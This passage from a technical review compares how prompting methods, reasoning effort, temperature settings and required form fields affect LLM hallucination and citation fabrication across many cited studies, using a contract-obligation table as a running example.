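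The direct prompt was more accurate than the tree prompt in all 12 combinations of model and image set. At a temperature of 0.7, GPT-4o identified 71% of traffic signs with the direct prompt and 58% with the tree prompt. For handwritten digits, the figures were 92% and 35%. Chain-of-thought without a fixed tree was more accurate than the tree prompt in 11 of the 12 combinations, but more accurate than the direct prompt in only three.

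Picking one of 90 objects takes about seven yes-or-no questions, so small error rates add up along the path. The models answered the tree's questions correctly 9.5 to 13.8 percentage points more often when given an object's name than when given only its image. Some of the loss came from answers that the software could not match to a branch.

Mesabah and colleagues repeated the comparison at T=0 on two of the image sets, and the direct prompt was still more accurate for every model. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 raised the tree's accuracy on traffic signs from 25% to 41% for Qwen-VL Max, but reduced it from 33% to 6% for a small Llama model. A temperature tuned for such a tree on one model could easily make it less accurate on another.

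The equivalent for a contract would be to ask whether an obligation belongs to the Contractor or the Client, then whether it concerns inspections or breakdowns, and so on until one clause remains. A wrong answer to the first question would guarantee a misaligned link. With only six clauses, showing the model all of them at once is simpler and probably safer.

### Invented names in generated tests

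Software testing provides far more data on Tree-of-Thoughts prompts that include a source. Ouédraogo, Kaboré and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt engineering in LLMs for automated unit test generation*, gave models the code of a Java class, a self-contained unit of a program, and asked for a file of tests. They used 690 classes, five prompts and up to four models, and generated 30 files for every combination. The models all date from 2022 and 2023 and ran at a temperature of 0.7.

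Both tree prompts fit in a single request. The plain one told the model to explore several lines of reasoning before selecting its tests. The guided one described three testers who reason together and refine the tests, much like the prompt with imagined experts that Hulbert tried on ChatGPT.

The paper's main percentages are easy to misread because they divide each prompt's successes by the total number of correctly written files from all five prompts. Even a prompt that never failed would score only around 20%. The raw counts are more useful. Summed over all models and datasets, they give the following rates for 43,260 requests per prompt.

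| Prompt | Valid Java syntax | Compiled |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 83.1% | 8.3% |
| Few-shot | 74.6% | 6.5% |
| Chain-of-thought | 76.3% | 8.5% |
| Plain tree | 78.6% | 6.9% |
| Guided tree | 83.0% | 17.3% |

A file has valid syntax if it follows Java's grammar. To compile, it must also refer to things that exist and use them in permitted ways, so the second column is closer to a test for fabrication. The guided tree doubled the compile rate of the direct prompt but produced no more files with valid syntax, so better formatting does not explain the gain. With the small model Mistral 7B, on one dataset, the guided tree reduced the share of files with valid syntax from 85% to 65% but raised the share that compiled from 4.4% to 13.5%.

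The overall figures mostly reflect two models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, on older code that may have been in their training data. The team also tested all four models on a smaller dataset of code written after May 2023. Chain-of-thought had the highest compile rate on this set, 9.5%, compared with 6.9% for the guided tree and 5.0% for the direct prompt. The set contained only 31 classes, so the ranking could change with different code. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the guided tree's advantage would carry over to documents a model has never seen.

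Most compile failures involved a symbol that the compiler could not find. On the newer code, these made up 86% of GPT-3.5's compile errors and 77% of GPT-4's. Those figures overstate the share that were fabrications, because the compiler gives the same message for a method that does not exist and for a real class that the model did not import. A smaller group of errors came from calling private parts of the program. These are more like misaligned links, because the item is real but the model uses it in the wrong place.

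Ouédraogo and colleagues argue that reasoning prompts reduce some of these errors more than others, but the evidence is doubtful. They credit chain-of-thought with lowering private-access errors on the newer code to 2.96% for GPT-3.5 and 1.50% for GPT-4, but one of their tables gives the same figures as the averages over all five prompts. The compile counts show that the guided tree helped some models, but these percentages can't show which kinds of error it prevented.

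A file that compiles may also test very little or expect the wrong result. Even with the best prompt, more than four in five files were unusable. EvoSuite, a conventional program that generates tests by searching through possible calls to the actual code, produced 16,560 files, of which 16,350 compiled. It produced no file in about a fifth of its attempts on one dataset, but its files almost never referred to code that did not exist.

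### Clinical notes and an extra reasoning step

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, studied a task much closer to the contract table. GPT-4 wrote clinical notes from transcripts of primary care consultations, always at a temperature of 0. The team, which was developing its own note-writing product, ran 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each. Two doctors compared every note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

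Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination. The team divided these into four types:

- 82 were fabrications, such as an urgent referral that nobody had mentioned.
- 56 were false negatives, such as a note that recorded no other significant symptoms when the patient had reported feeling tired and hot.
- 33 mixed up real details, for instance by placing a patient's exposure to mould and dust in the workplace when it was at home.
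- 20 invented a cause, such as attributing chest pain to stress when the doctor had not.

Omissions were more common, affecting 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), but 17% of them were major, compared with 44% of hallucinations. The doctors classified an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

The prompts made a large difference. The table compares three of the experiments.

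| Approach | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| Chain-of-thought fact extraction, then a note | 25 | 47 | 188 |
| Revised structured prompt | 1 | 10 | 74 |

In the second approach, a chain-of-thought prompt broke the transcript into short, separate facts, and another call turned those facts into a note. Minor hallucinations also rose, from 5 to 29. This experiment produced 54 of the study's 191 hallucinations and did worse than the team's original, less structured prompt. GPT-4 ran at T=0 throughout, so greedy decoding did not prevent the problem.

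However, chain-of-thought may not be the main cause, because the second call apparently worked from the extracted facts instead of the transcript. If the first call recorded "cough" and "three weeks" as separate facts, the second lacked the information to connect them reliably, and it could not recover anything the first had missed. A Tree-of-Thoughts system that sends the source only at its first step would have the same weakness. An experiment that kept the transcript in both prompts could separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of losing the source.

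The revised structured prompt was longer and more specific but did not ask for more reasoning. It gave a detailed template for the note, told the model to include everything the patient had denied, and allowed the status "unknown" when the transcript did not mention something. It also dropped a warning that every decision was "life or death". The fall in major omissions from 24 to 10 is reasonably convincing, but the fall in major hallucinations from 4 to 1 is not. If each of the five hallucinations were equally likely to occur under either prompt, a split at least that uneven would happen 37.5% of the time.

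More specific instructions also helped with structured output. The notes had 61 major omissions when the team first asked for JSON, and none after three rounds of changes, mostly to the writing rules and field descriptions. Total hallucinations fell only from 4 to 3, so nearly all the improvement came from including more of what was in the transcript.

Asgari and colleagues also tried a second call to review and revise the finished note. It reduced major errors when the original prompt was poor, but made only a slight difference when the prompt was good. Self-criticism did worse in Barkley and van der Merwe's experiment, perhaps because their 8-billion-parameter model was a much weaker critic than the GPT-4 used by Asgari and colleagues.

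### Where chain-of-thought reduces hallucination

The strongest evidence in favour of reasoning prompts also comes from medicine. Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models, both general and medical, on tasks involving medical reasoning and biomedical information. They compared each model's hallucinations with and without a chain-of-thought prompt, and found fewer with the prompt in 86.4% of the comparisons. A result this consistent across models is hard to dismiss as chance, but the percentage doesn't show how large the reductions were.

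*Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* (Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen, 2025) also reports that chain-of-thought significantly reduced hallucination, but only in "prompt-sensitive" cases. It defines prompt sensitivity as the average distance between a model's hallucination rate under each prompt and its mean rate over all prompts, which was about 8 percentage points for the median model. This definition limits the finding, because a case counts as prompt-sensitive only if changing the prompt makes a large difference.

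These results are compatible with the clinical-note study because the tasks are different. A medical question often needs several steps, such as working out which diagnosis fits a set of symptoms, and writing them down can help the model detect a conflict. A clinical note mostly needs details already in the transcript, which the model may lose or rearrange in an extra step. The contract table takes some reasoning, to decide that "may" in clause 6 creates a right and not a duty, but the quote only has to be copied. A sensible design would let the model reason about which clauses create obligations, but keep the full contract in the prompt when the model fills in the table.

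## Reasoning models, which search by themselves and often fix the temperature

As of late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all removed or restricted the temperature setting on their newer models, so someone who builds the contract table with a leading model often can't set it. They also have little reason to write a tree prompt, because the model already tries out alternatives in its internal reasoning. They can instead choose how long the model reasons. Longer reasoning often helps a model read its input accurately, but it can also lead the model to answer questions it should have left blank.

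### Reasoning in place of a tree

In Tree-of-Thoughts, a developer designs the search by hand, while reasoning models learn to explore through reinforcement learning. The model writes out long reasoning, and training rewards it when the final answer is right, so the habits that led to right answers become more common. Salah and Muneer (2026), in *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, note that the open model DeepSeek-R1 developed self-verification and reflection in this way. With the lift contract, such a model might first match the monthly inspection to clause 4, then recognize that clause 4 only concerns reports and go back to clause 2 before it writes the first row.

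This takes one call, while the three-step tree for the same contract took 51. But it is closer to the prompt with imagined experts than to a real search, because the model writes everything in a single stream. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, call this the sequential approach and describe it as the dominant way to use extra computation on an answer. The alternative is the parallel approach, which includes self-consistency.

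Elaborate prompts can now be counterproductive. Anthropic tells users who move to Claude Opus 5 to delete instructions to check its work, because the model already checks it and the instructions make it check too much. Salah and Muneer cite a 2025 study by Meincke and colleagues, which found that telling a reasoning model to work step by step adds very little. The main control on these models is an effort setting, which for Claude Opus 5 runs from low to max. Anthropic recommends testing max effort on demanding work but warns that it can cause overthinking on simpler tasks, and a six-clause contract is a simple task.

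### Which models still accept a temperature

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature and top-p settings from any request that uses reasoning. Reasoning can't be turned off on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so developers can't set the temperature on those two models. Anthropic's restriction applies whether or not the model reasons. LiteLLM, a tool for calling models from many companies, documents the same restriction for Claude Fable 5.1.

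| Model | Can users set the temperature? |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning turned off |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 | No, any value except the default returns an error |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | No, the setting has no effect |
| Grok-4.1 (2025) | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Yes, and its documentation recommends 0.5 to 0.7 |

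Google's developer site used to recommend leaving Gemini 3's temperature at the default of 1.0, according to *Gemini 3.1 pro preview & temperature setting tooltip*, a post on Google's developer forum. The poster strongly disagreed, saying that at 1.0 the model kept making unrequested changes to code. Google then deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k on 21 July 2026 (Google, 2026), and its current model guide tells developers to remove all three. In a blog post on the change, the software developer Schmalbach warns that existing software can still send requests with T=0 without being rejected, so a team may believe it is using greedy decoding when it is not.

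Endless repetition is probably part of the reason for these changes. Salah and Muneer report that DeepSeek recommends 0.5 to 0.7 partly to prevent it, and Roig found that loops were most common at T=0 in models that read long documents. Greedy decoding has more chances to get stuck in a loop when the reasoning is long.

Losing control of the temperature may not matter much for hallucination, since Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated about equally often at T=0 and T=1 in the *HALLUHARD* test. But it rules out some of the methods described earlier, such as using T=0 for quotes and a higher value for descriptions. OpenAI also tells developers to stop requesting token probabilities when reasoning is on, which rules out detectors that depend on them. Detectors that compare several answers to the same prompt still work, provided the answers vary enough at the fixed temperature.

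### Temperature and prompt on one reasoning model

Users of GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6 Luna can use reasoning or set the temperature, but not both. An experiment published by Salah and Muneer in April 2026 suggests that reasoning is usually more useful, at least for hard mathematics. They tested Grok-4.1 on 39 olympiad-level problems, using a direct prompt and one that began "Solve this step by step". They ran both prompts with reasoning on and off, at four temperatures, and took one answer each time.

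| Temperature | Reasoning on, direct prompt | Reasoning on, step-by-step prompt | Reasoning off, both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 of 39 | 21 of 39 | 7 of 78 |
| 0.4 | 23 of 39 | 21 of 39 | 6 of 78 |
| 0.7 | 23 of 39 | 20 of 39 | 7 of 78 |
| 1.0 | 20 of 39 | 23 of 39 | 3 of 78 |

Salah and Muneer conclude that users should choose the temperature and the prompt together, because the direct prompt did best at moderate temperatures and the step-by-step prompt did best at 1.0. Their data are too few to support this, since the standard error of each count in the first two columns is about three problems, as large as any gap between the two prompts. Over all four temperatures, the direct prompt solved 87 of 156 and the step-by-step prompt solved 85.

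They also report that reasoning multiplied the number of problems solved by 6 at T=0 and by 14.3 at T=1. Nearly all of that increase comes from the score without reasoning, which fell from 7 of 78 problems to 3. With reasoning, the model solved 42 at T=0 and 43 at T=1. The grading method mattered more than the temperature. Checking the answers by hand raised overall accuracy from 22–24% to 29–32%, mostly because the automatic grader had rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form.

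The experiment measured problem solving without a source text, and wrong answers to olympiad problems usually come from faulty reasoning. The results therefore provide no direct evidence about invented clauses or misplaced quotes.

### Better reading, with mixed results on prediction

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to grounded generation. They built small artificial worlds in which a program records every fact, described them to models in text, and asked questions about them. They counted any answer that was false in that world as a hallucination. The main set uses game maps with rooms, objects and hazards such as fire and rising water. Some questions only require reading, such as whether the description includes a red key. Others are causal and require a prediction, such as which tiles will still be dry in three steps.

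With extended thinking (Anthropic's name for its reasoning mode), Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate fell from 2.8% to 1.1% on the reading questions but rose from 19.7% to 24.0% on the causal questions. Claude Opus 4.6's error rate fell from 3.7% to 1.7% on the reading questions and rose from 20.1% to 25.2% on the causal ones.

Liu and colleagues hypothesize that a reading question has a clear answer the model can find by going through the text carefully, while a causal question requires it to simulate events, and longer reasoning gives it more chances to make up plausible intermediate states. They did not test this by examining the reasoning. Their other results give it little support, because the rise in causal errors did not recur in the two other kinds of world they tested, chess positions and records of commands typed into a Linux computer.

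| Questions | Sonnet 4.6, no reasoning | Sonnet 4.6, medium reasoning | GPT-5.5, no reasoning | GPT-5.5, medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maps, reading | 2.8% | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Maps, causal | 19.7% | 24.0% | 24.5% | 25.3% |
| Chess, reading | 33.3% | 10.7% | 47.3% | 0.0% |
| Chess, causal | 49.0% | 44.0% | 43.0% | 1.0% |
| Linux records, reading | 25.7% | 18.1% | 18.1% | 1.0% |
| Linux records, causal | 10.4% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 0.9% |

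Chess also requires simulation, since the causal questions are about the board after one or two more moves, yet reasoning nearly eliminated GPT-5.5's errors there. Reasoning also reduced Sonnet 4.6's error rate from 56.1% to 38.5% on one of the hardest causal map levels, which combines flood and fire with a notice board that gives false timings. The rise in errors may depend on something particular to the other maps.

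The reading questions matter most for the contract table, because finding a clause number or copying a deadline requires no prediction. Reasoning mostly helps on these questions, though more is not always better. On the maps, Sonnet 4.6's reading errors fell to about 1% with medium or high effort but returned to 2.5% at max effort.

The Linux records also included questions that the record did not settle, where the right answer was usually some form of "cannot determine". These questions resemble trap questions and were the hardest kind for the strongest models. GPT-5.5 got 19.2% of them wrong without reasoning, 23.1% with medium effort and 15.7% with high effort. These differences could be chance, since there were only about 100 such questions. But reasoning clearly helped much less here than on reading questions, where it almost eliminated GPT-5.5's errors.

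### Hallucination inside the reasoning

Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, did examine the reasoning itself, but in models that work with images. They split the reasoning of a small model, R1-Onevision-7B, into steps. GPT-5 labelled each step as normal or "divergent" (proceeding by association), and three people checked the labels. The hallucination rate was about five times as high in divergent steps as in normal ones.

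This is some of the most direct evidence that exploration itself can introduce unsupported content, but the labels may exaggerate the effect. A step that mentions a dog when the picture has none tends to look associative because of that error, so the annotators may partly have been labelling the hallucinations themselves. Ma and colleagues provide some independent support with an intervention that used the model's uncertainty about the image to identify divergent steps, then made tokens that fitted the image poorly less likely in those steps. This reduced the main hallucination score on image descriptions from 23.8 to 16.0 for another small model, GRIT-3B.

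They also found that errors in the reasoning carried over into the answer, with a correlation above 0.96 between the hallucination rates in the two parts. When the model wrote its answer, less than 4% of its attention went to the image and most went to its own reasoning. If text models treat a contract in the same way, the final table depends largely on the model's notes, even though the full contract is still in the input. That would be a milder version of the problem in Asgari and colleagues' clinical notes, where the second call apparently had only the notes. However, a 7-billion-parameter image model is weak evidence about how a much larger model reads text, and the improvement in reading that Liu and colleagues measured is evidence against text models behaving this way.

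### Longer reasoning and the decision to answer

Zhao and colleagues tested how reasoning for longer affects 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions. The models had no source and no search tool. Most prompts told the model to answer only if it was sure and otherwise to say that it didn't know. The researchers counted every wrong answer as a hallucination and calculated the rate as a share of all questions, including those the model declined. The table shows the clearest changes on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

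| Model | Change in hallucination rate with longer reasoning |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Up 25 points |
| GPT-5 mini | Up more than 15 points |
| o3-mini | Up 12 points |
| GPT-5 | Up 9 points |
| Grok-3 mini | Down 4.4 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Down more than 12 points |

Gemini 2.5 Flash also hallucinated more, by over 5 points on all three sets. Most of the remaining models showed no consistent trend. Accuracy rarely improved much. For o4-mini, it stayed almost unchanged when the reasoning was more than eight times as long.

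Longer reasoning changed hallucination rates mostly by making the models more or less likely to guess instead of declining to answer. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned for longer on SimpleQA, 95.0% of its new hallucinations were on questions it had previously declined. For Grok-3 mini, which hallucinated less, 93.1% of the hallucinations that disappeared became refusals and the rest became correct answers. The figure for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B was 88.8%.

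Zhao and colleagues also see signs of confirmation bias. In one example, gpt-oss-20b first suggested that a researcher had "maybe" received an honour in 2005, then invented supporting details and ended up expressing fair confidence in the date, which was wrong. As further evidence, they report that the wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through this model's reasoning at low effort, but only 17.2% through at high effort. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reasoning at high effort was more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appeared later in tokens.

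Zhao and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the small gains in accuracy. A model that never learned someone's birthday can't work it out by thinking, because further computation adds no information about an arbitrary fact. The lift contract states its payment deadline, so longer reasoning can help the model find it. If the contract leaves out the interest rate for late payment, however, reasoning likewise can't supply it, and a model that becomes more willing to guess could fill that field with an invented rate. Zhao and colleagues did not test documents, so how often this happens is an open question.

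### Two opposite results on invented references

Two studies of academic references reached very different conclusions about reasoning. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash list ten well-known journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics, from memory, at a temperature of 1.0. Asking for journal articles made the task deliberately awkward, because computer scientists publish much of their best-known work at conferences. The prompt required the models to fill in every field of each reference and gave them no way to decline. Students then looked up each reference.

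| Result | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, but openly not a journal article | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Real paper, falsely presented as a journal article | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Invented paper | 8.8% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |

Niimi calls the second kind of error distortion. With reasoning, for example, a model gave the correct title and authors of a paper from the NeurIPS conference but placed it in an IEEE journal, with an invented volume and page range. This is close to a misaligned link, and someone who only searches for the title will miss the error. Despite the paper's title, distortion did not replace fabrication. Both rose, although the rise in fabrication was statistically significant only for Gemini. (For GPT-5.2 it is also uncertain in size, since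 another table gives 20 invented papers out of 250 without reasoning, which is 8.0%.)

Niimi concludes that reasoning replaces honest violations of the instructions with errors that are harder to detect. That is true of the totals, but among entries presented as journal articles, the share that was false (distorted or invented) fell. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 presented about a quarter of its entries as journal articles, and roughly half of those were false. With reasoning, it presented 87% as journal articles, and about a quarter of those were false. For Gemini, the false share fell slightly, from about 38% to 34%. These figures assume that all the invented papers were presented as journal articles. A reader who wanted journal articles would therefore have been better off with reasoning, at least for GPT-5.2, though the error rate was still high.

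Campbell, Kallmes and Cichewicz, in *Configuration Over Content*, found a much larger benefit. In an audit presented at the ISPOR Europe health research conference in November 2026, they had one widely used commercial model write narrative reviews on how common type 2 diabetes is in various groups. With reasoning on, 1 of 71 references was fabricated, compared with 21 of 54 with reasoning off and 5 of 27 on the free version of the product.

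A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, but it comes from very few documents. There were three questions and five configurations, so the 71 references probably came from about six reviews. Some of the reasoning runs also had web search. Search did not reduce fabrication when reasoning was off, but a reasoning model may make better use of it, and Campbell and colleagues give only one figure for all the reasoning runs. They do not name the model. They work for Nested Knowledge, which sells software for evidence reviews, and their conclusion recommends specialised tools of that general kind.

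Much of the disagreement may come from whether the models were free to leave references out. Niimi's prompt required ten complete entries, whether or not the model could recall ten suitable articles. Campbell and colleagues set no number, and the model kept its reference lists short even though the prompt asked for a comprehensive review. A reasoning model can drop a doubtful reference in Campbell and colleagues' task but must replace it in Niimi's. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving the same model both kinds of prompt, but it fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that most of the change in hallucination came from whether the model answered at all. A contract table that lists whatever obligations the model finds is more like Campbell and colleagues' task, while a form with a compulsory box for the late-payment interest rate is more like Niimi's.

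## Prompts and checks that tie each statement to a passage

Prompts that require the model to cite the source at every step seem to help modestly when they include the source and it contains the information the model needs. When the source is missing or lacks the requested detail, asking for references or completed fields can lead the model to invent them. Checking the finished output can catch many of these inventions, but finding obligations the model left out requires a separate step.

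### Tagging the facts before answering

Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, describe Highlighted Chain of Thought, which works as follows:

1. The prompt gives eight worked examples and then the new question.
2. The model copies out the question and puts numbered tags around the key facts.
3. The model reasons step by step, and puts the matching number around each statement that uses one of those facts.

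Software then shows the tags as coloured highlights. To prepare the examples, people tagged 15 questions and answers by hand, counting a phrase as a key fact if the question couldn't be answered without it. GPT-4o used these 15 to tag eight examples for each set of questions.

For the lift contract, the model would copy out all six clauses and might tag "within four hours of a reported breakdown" as fact 2. It would then put the same tag around the deadline in the table. A program could find any clause the model had altered by removing the tags from the copy and comparing it with the original. But copying a file of several hundred pages takes a lot of computation, and the method had no significant advantage on two sets of extremely long questions.

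Nguyen and colleagues tested up to five models from 2024 on 22 sets of questions. Highlighting raised accuracy over ordinary chain-of-thought by an average of 2.0 to 2.6 points on most kinds of task and by 11.4 points on puzzles with an unusual condition. In one such puzzle, the original pair of lions is permanently infertile, and the model must say how many pairs there will be after 13 months. A small model trained on ordinary chain-of-thought answers calculated 8,192, while the same model trained on highlighted answers correctly gave one. A contract with an unusual deadline presents a similar risk, because the model may give the usual deadline instead of the one in the contract.

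The team measured hallucination in two ways, both with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The first, SelfCheckGPT, samples several more answers to the same prompt, and an LLM judge checks whether they agree with each sentence of the original answer. In the second, a judge looked for specific errors, such as contradicting the question or calculating incorrectly.

| Questions | SelfCheckGPT score, ordinary | SelfCheckGPT score, highlighted | Answers with an error, ordinary | Answers with an error, highlighted |
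|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, sentences reordered | 12.75 | 7.01 | 12.0% | 6.0% |
| School maths, numbers changed | 44.60 | 36.18 | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Spatial descriptions | 17.33 | 16.24 | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| Reading comprehension | 8.57 | 4.88 | 14.5% | 14.0% |
| Putting seven objects in order | 22.87 | 10.31 | 21.5% | 12.5% |
| Average | 21.22 | 14.92 | 28.5% | 24.2% |

The SelfCheckGPT score fell by 30%, but like semantic entropy, it partly measures consistency. Highlighting made answers more consistent, and on the ordering puzzles it raised the share of questions with the same final answer in all five runs from 51.2% to 62.4%. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that greater consistency lowers the score whether or not the answers are right.

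The second measure avoids this problem and shows a smaller improvement of about 15%. For the maths questions with changed numbers, the SelfCheckGPT score fell by 8 points, but the share of answers with an error stayed the same. Reading comprehension, the closest of the five to a contract table, improved by only half a point.

In a separate comparison on three sets of questions, highlighting averaged 88.0% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for chain-of-thought and 84.7% for Tree-of-Thoughts. Correct links explain only part of the gain over chain-of-thought, because about a third of it remained when the team deliberately mismatched the tags in the worked examples. Repeating the question may account for some of what remained, since it also helped slightly without any tags.

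### Highlights can mislead readers

Nguyen and colleagues also gave 63 students up to two minutes per answer to judge whether it was right, with or without highlights. Highlights cut the average time from 62 to 47 seconds. They raised accuracy from 79% to 84% on right answers but lowered it from 72% to 55% on wrong ones, little better than guessing.

The team estimates that highlights would still improve accuracy overall, because most answers in real use are right. However, the students' scores varied so much that the gain on right answers could easily be chance, while the loss on wrong ones probably isn't. Accepting a wrong row is also usually worse than rechecking a right one. The quote column in a contract table may also lead people to accept wrong rows, because an exact quote beside a wrong obligation makes the row look already verified.

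### Trees that use quotes or a limited vocabulary

Tree-of-Quote, another method from 2025, has the model support its reasoning with quotes, then scores them. But the model generates the quotes without retrieving any document, so it can invent them too. An invented quote may still get a high score for being relevant and well written. If the prompt supplied the contract, a text search could remove invented quotes before the evaluator scored the rest.

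In *STOC-TOT*, Bi, Hajialigol and colleagues (2025) gave models questions that require facts from several passages, along with a mix of relevant and irrelevant source passages. The model splits the question into smaller ones and answers each from the passages. It then estimates the probability that each branch of reasoning is on the right path, partly by considering whether the evidence fully supports the answer. The software multiplies these estimates along each branch and picks the branch with the highest product.

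The method also limits answers to words that appear in the question or the passages. Constrained decoding enforced this limit for the Llama models. OpenAI's models did not give the team the access needed for constrained decoding, so the team could only request the limit in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of 200 HotpotQA questions for which the answer exactly matched the answer key, at a temperature of 0.5.

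| Model | Chain-of-thought | Tree-of-Thoughts | STOC-ToT, any words | STOC-ToT, limited words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52.0% | 55.0% | 59.5% | 62.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.5% | 36.5% | 40.5% | 45.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 33.5% | 35.5% | 40.5% | 43.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.5% | 30.5% | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 30.5% | 29.5% | 31.0% | 31.0% |

Bi and colleagues credit the word limit with reducing hallucination, but they measured only whether answers matched the answer key. Their scoring marked "1969 to 1974" wrong because the key had "1969 until 1974", so a limit that pushes the model towards the source's wording can raise the score without making any answer more truthful. The gains are small (2.5 points is five questions), and they were no larger when software enforced the limit than when the prompt only requested it.

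Restricting the output to words found in the lift contract would block "insurance" and "24". It would still allow the invented duty "The Contractor shall pay each invoice within four hours", because every word of it is in the contract. Tree-of-Thoughts prompting is also slow. On 50 questions with Llama 2 13B, it took 75 minutes, compared with 14 for chain-of-thought.

### When the request demands something the model does not have

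Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, generated 36 academic-style documents with four systems, including Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1, and checked the references against scholarly databases. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references, while prompts without such requirements more often produced unsupported claims. The sample is small, at nine documents per system, but the results suggest that requiring citations can change the kind of hallucination without removing it.

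In a larger experiment, reported in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) asked four models for academic paragraphs with references, at a temperature of 0 and without a source. When the prompt also required publication dates within a certain period, usually a recent one, the share of Claude Sonnet's references that a program could verify fell from 38.1% to 11.9%. For GPT-4o, it fell from 23.5% to 1.9%. At most 2.6% of any model's references had dates outside the period, so the models met the date requirement even while listing papers that the program could not find.

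Asking for more references did not always have this effect. When the prompt asked for a literature survey with eight references instead of five, Claude Sonnet's verified share rose to 47.5%. The effect seems to depend on whether the model can meet the request. It may be able to cite eight real papers on a topic but none from the required years.

A required field in a form creates the same problem. If the contract table has a required field for the late-payment interest rate but the contract doesn't state one, any percentage in that field is fabricated. Constrained decoding can even prevent the model from refusing to fill it in.

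*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested this on 13 models. The input was a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. The models had to describe the reaction to the post in prose, in a form that allowed "insufficient evidence", or in a form that required an answer in every field. The table shows how often they invented a reaction.

| Model | Prose | Form with a way out | Form with required answers |
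|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% (mostly refused) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% (always refused) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The form clearly caused GPT-5.5's hallucinations, and an instruction not to infer the mood made no difference when the fields were compulsory. But nine of the 13 models invented a reaction in at least 82% of their prose answers, so the form can explain little of their behaviour, although Usman argues that it causes hallucination more generally.

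The type of field also affects whether a model invents an answer. In a second test, GPT-5.5 filled in forms about customer calls that nobody had transcribed. In all 20 cases, it invented the customer's mood, which it selected from a fixed list. It never invented a quote, because it could write "no quote available" in the text field.

Allowing "not stated" is therefore an easy improvement for a contract form, but it may not work with a small model. With constrained decoding, five small open models never used such an option in the three fields where they were inventing a reaction. *ExtractBench* also distinguishes a field explicitly marked as empty from one missing from the output. A team could require every field to appear but let the model mark it as empty, which would distinguish a contract with no interest rate from an output that left the field out.

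Some prompts require the model to invent a value. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, instructs the model to fill required fields even when the image lacks the information. A text field normally gets "#", and a field with fixed options gets the first option unless the form sets a default. Readers can recognize "#" as a placeholder, but a plausible first option, such as an interest rate, looks the same as a value taken from the image.

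### Five layers of defence for rewritten résumés

A July 2026 study combines instructions in the prompt with checks on the output, and also varies the temperature. Indukuri and Agrawal (2026), in *Grounded Optimization*, had models rewrite résumés to suit job advertisements. The original résumé is the source, and the advertisement tempts the model to add skills the candidate lacks. They describe four types of error:

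- Temporal fabrication adds a technology that did not exist when the candidate held the job.
- Cross-domain contamination adds services from the wrong cloud-computing company, for example by giving someone who used only Amazon's services experience with Microsoft's.
- Structural mutation merges or drops items, which is a kind of omission.
- Content fabrication invents employers, qualifications or figures.

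The system has five layers of defence:

1. The prompt includes the candidate's career dates and the release dates of various technologies.
2. A program looks for 257 cloud services and restores the original text if the rewrite introduces a new provider.
3. A program counts jobs and bullet points, and rejects a version that loses a job or more than one bullet point from any job.
4. The prompt forbids invented companies, altered education and reduced lists.
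5. A separate model compares the rewrite with the original and can send it back.

After three failed attempts, the system merges the best version with the original text so that nothing is lost.

Indukuri and Agrawal tested the system on 25 invented résumés, using job advertisements designed to provoke hallucination. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 nano. The last two columns give total counts, excluding cloud-service errors.

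| Temperature | Errors per résumé, no defences | Errors per résumé, all defences | Other errors, no defences | Other errors, all defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.48 | 0.12 | 7 | 3 |
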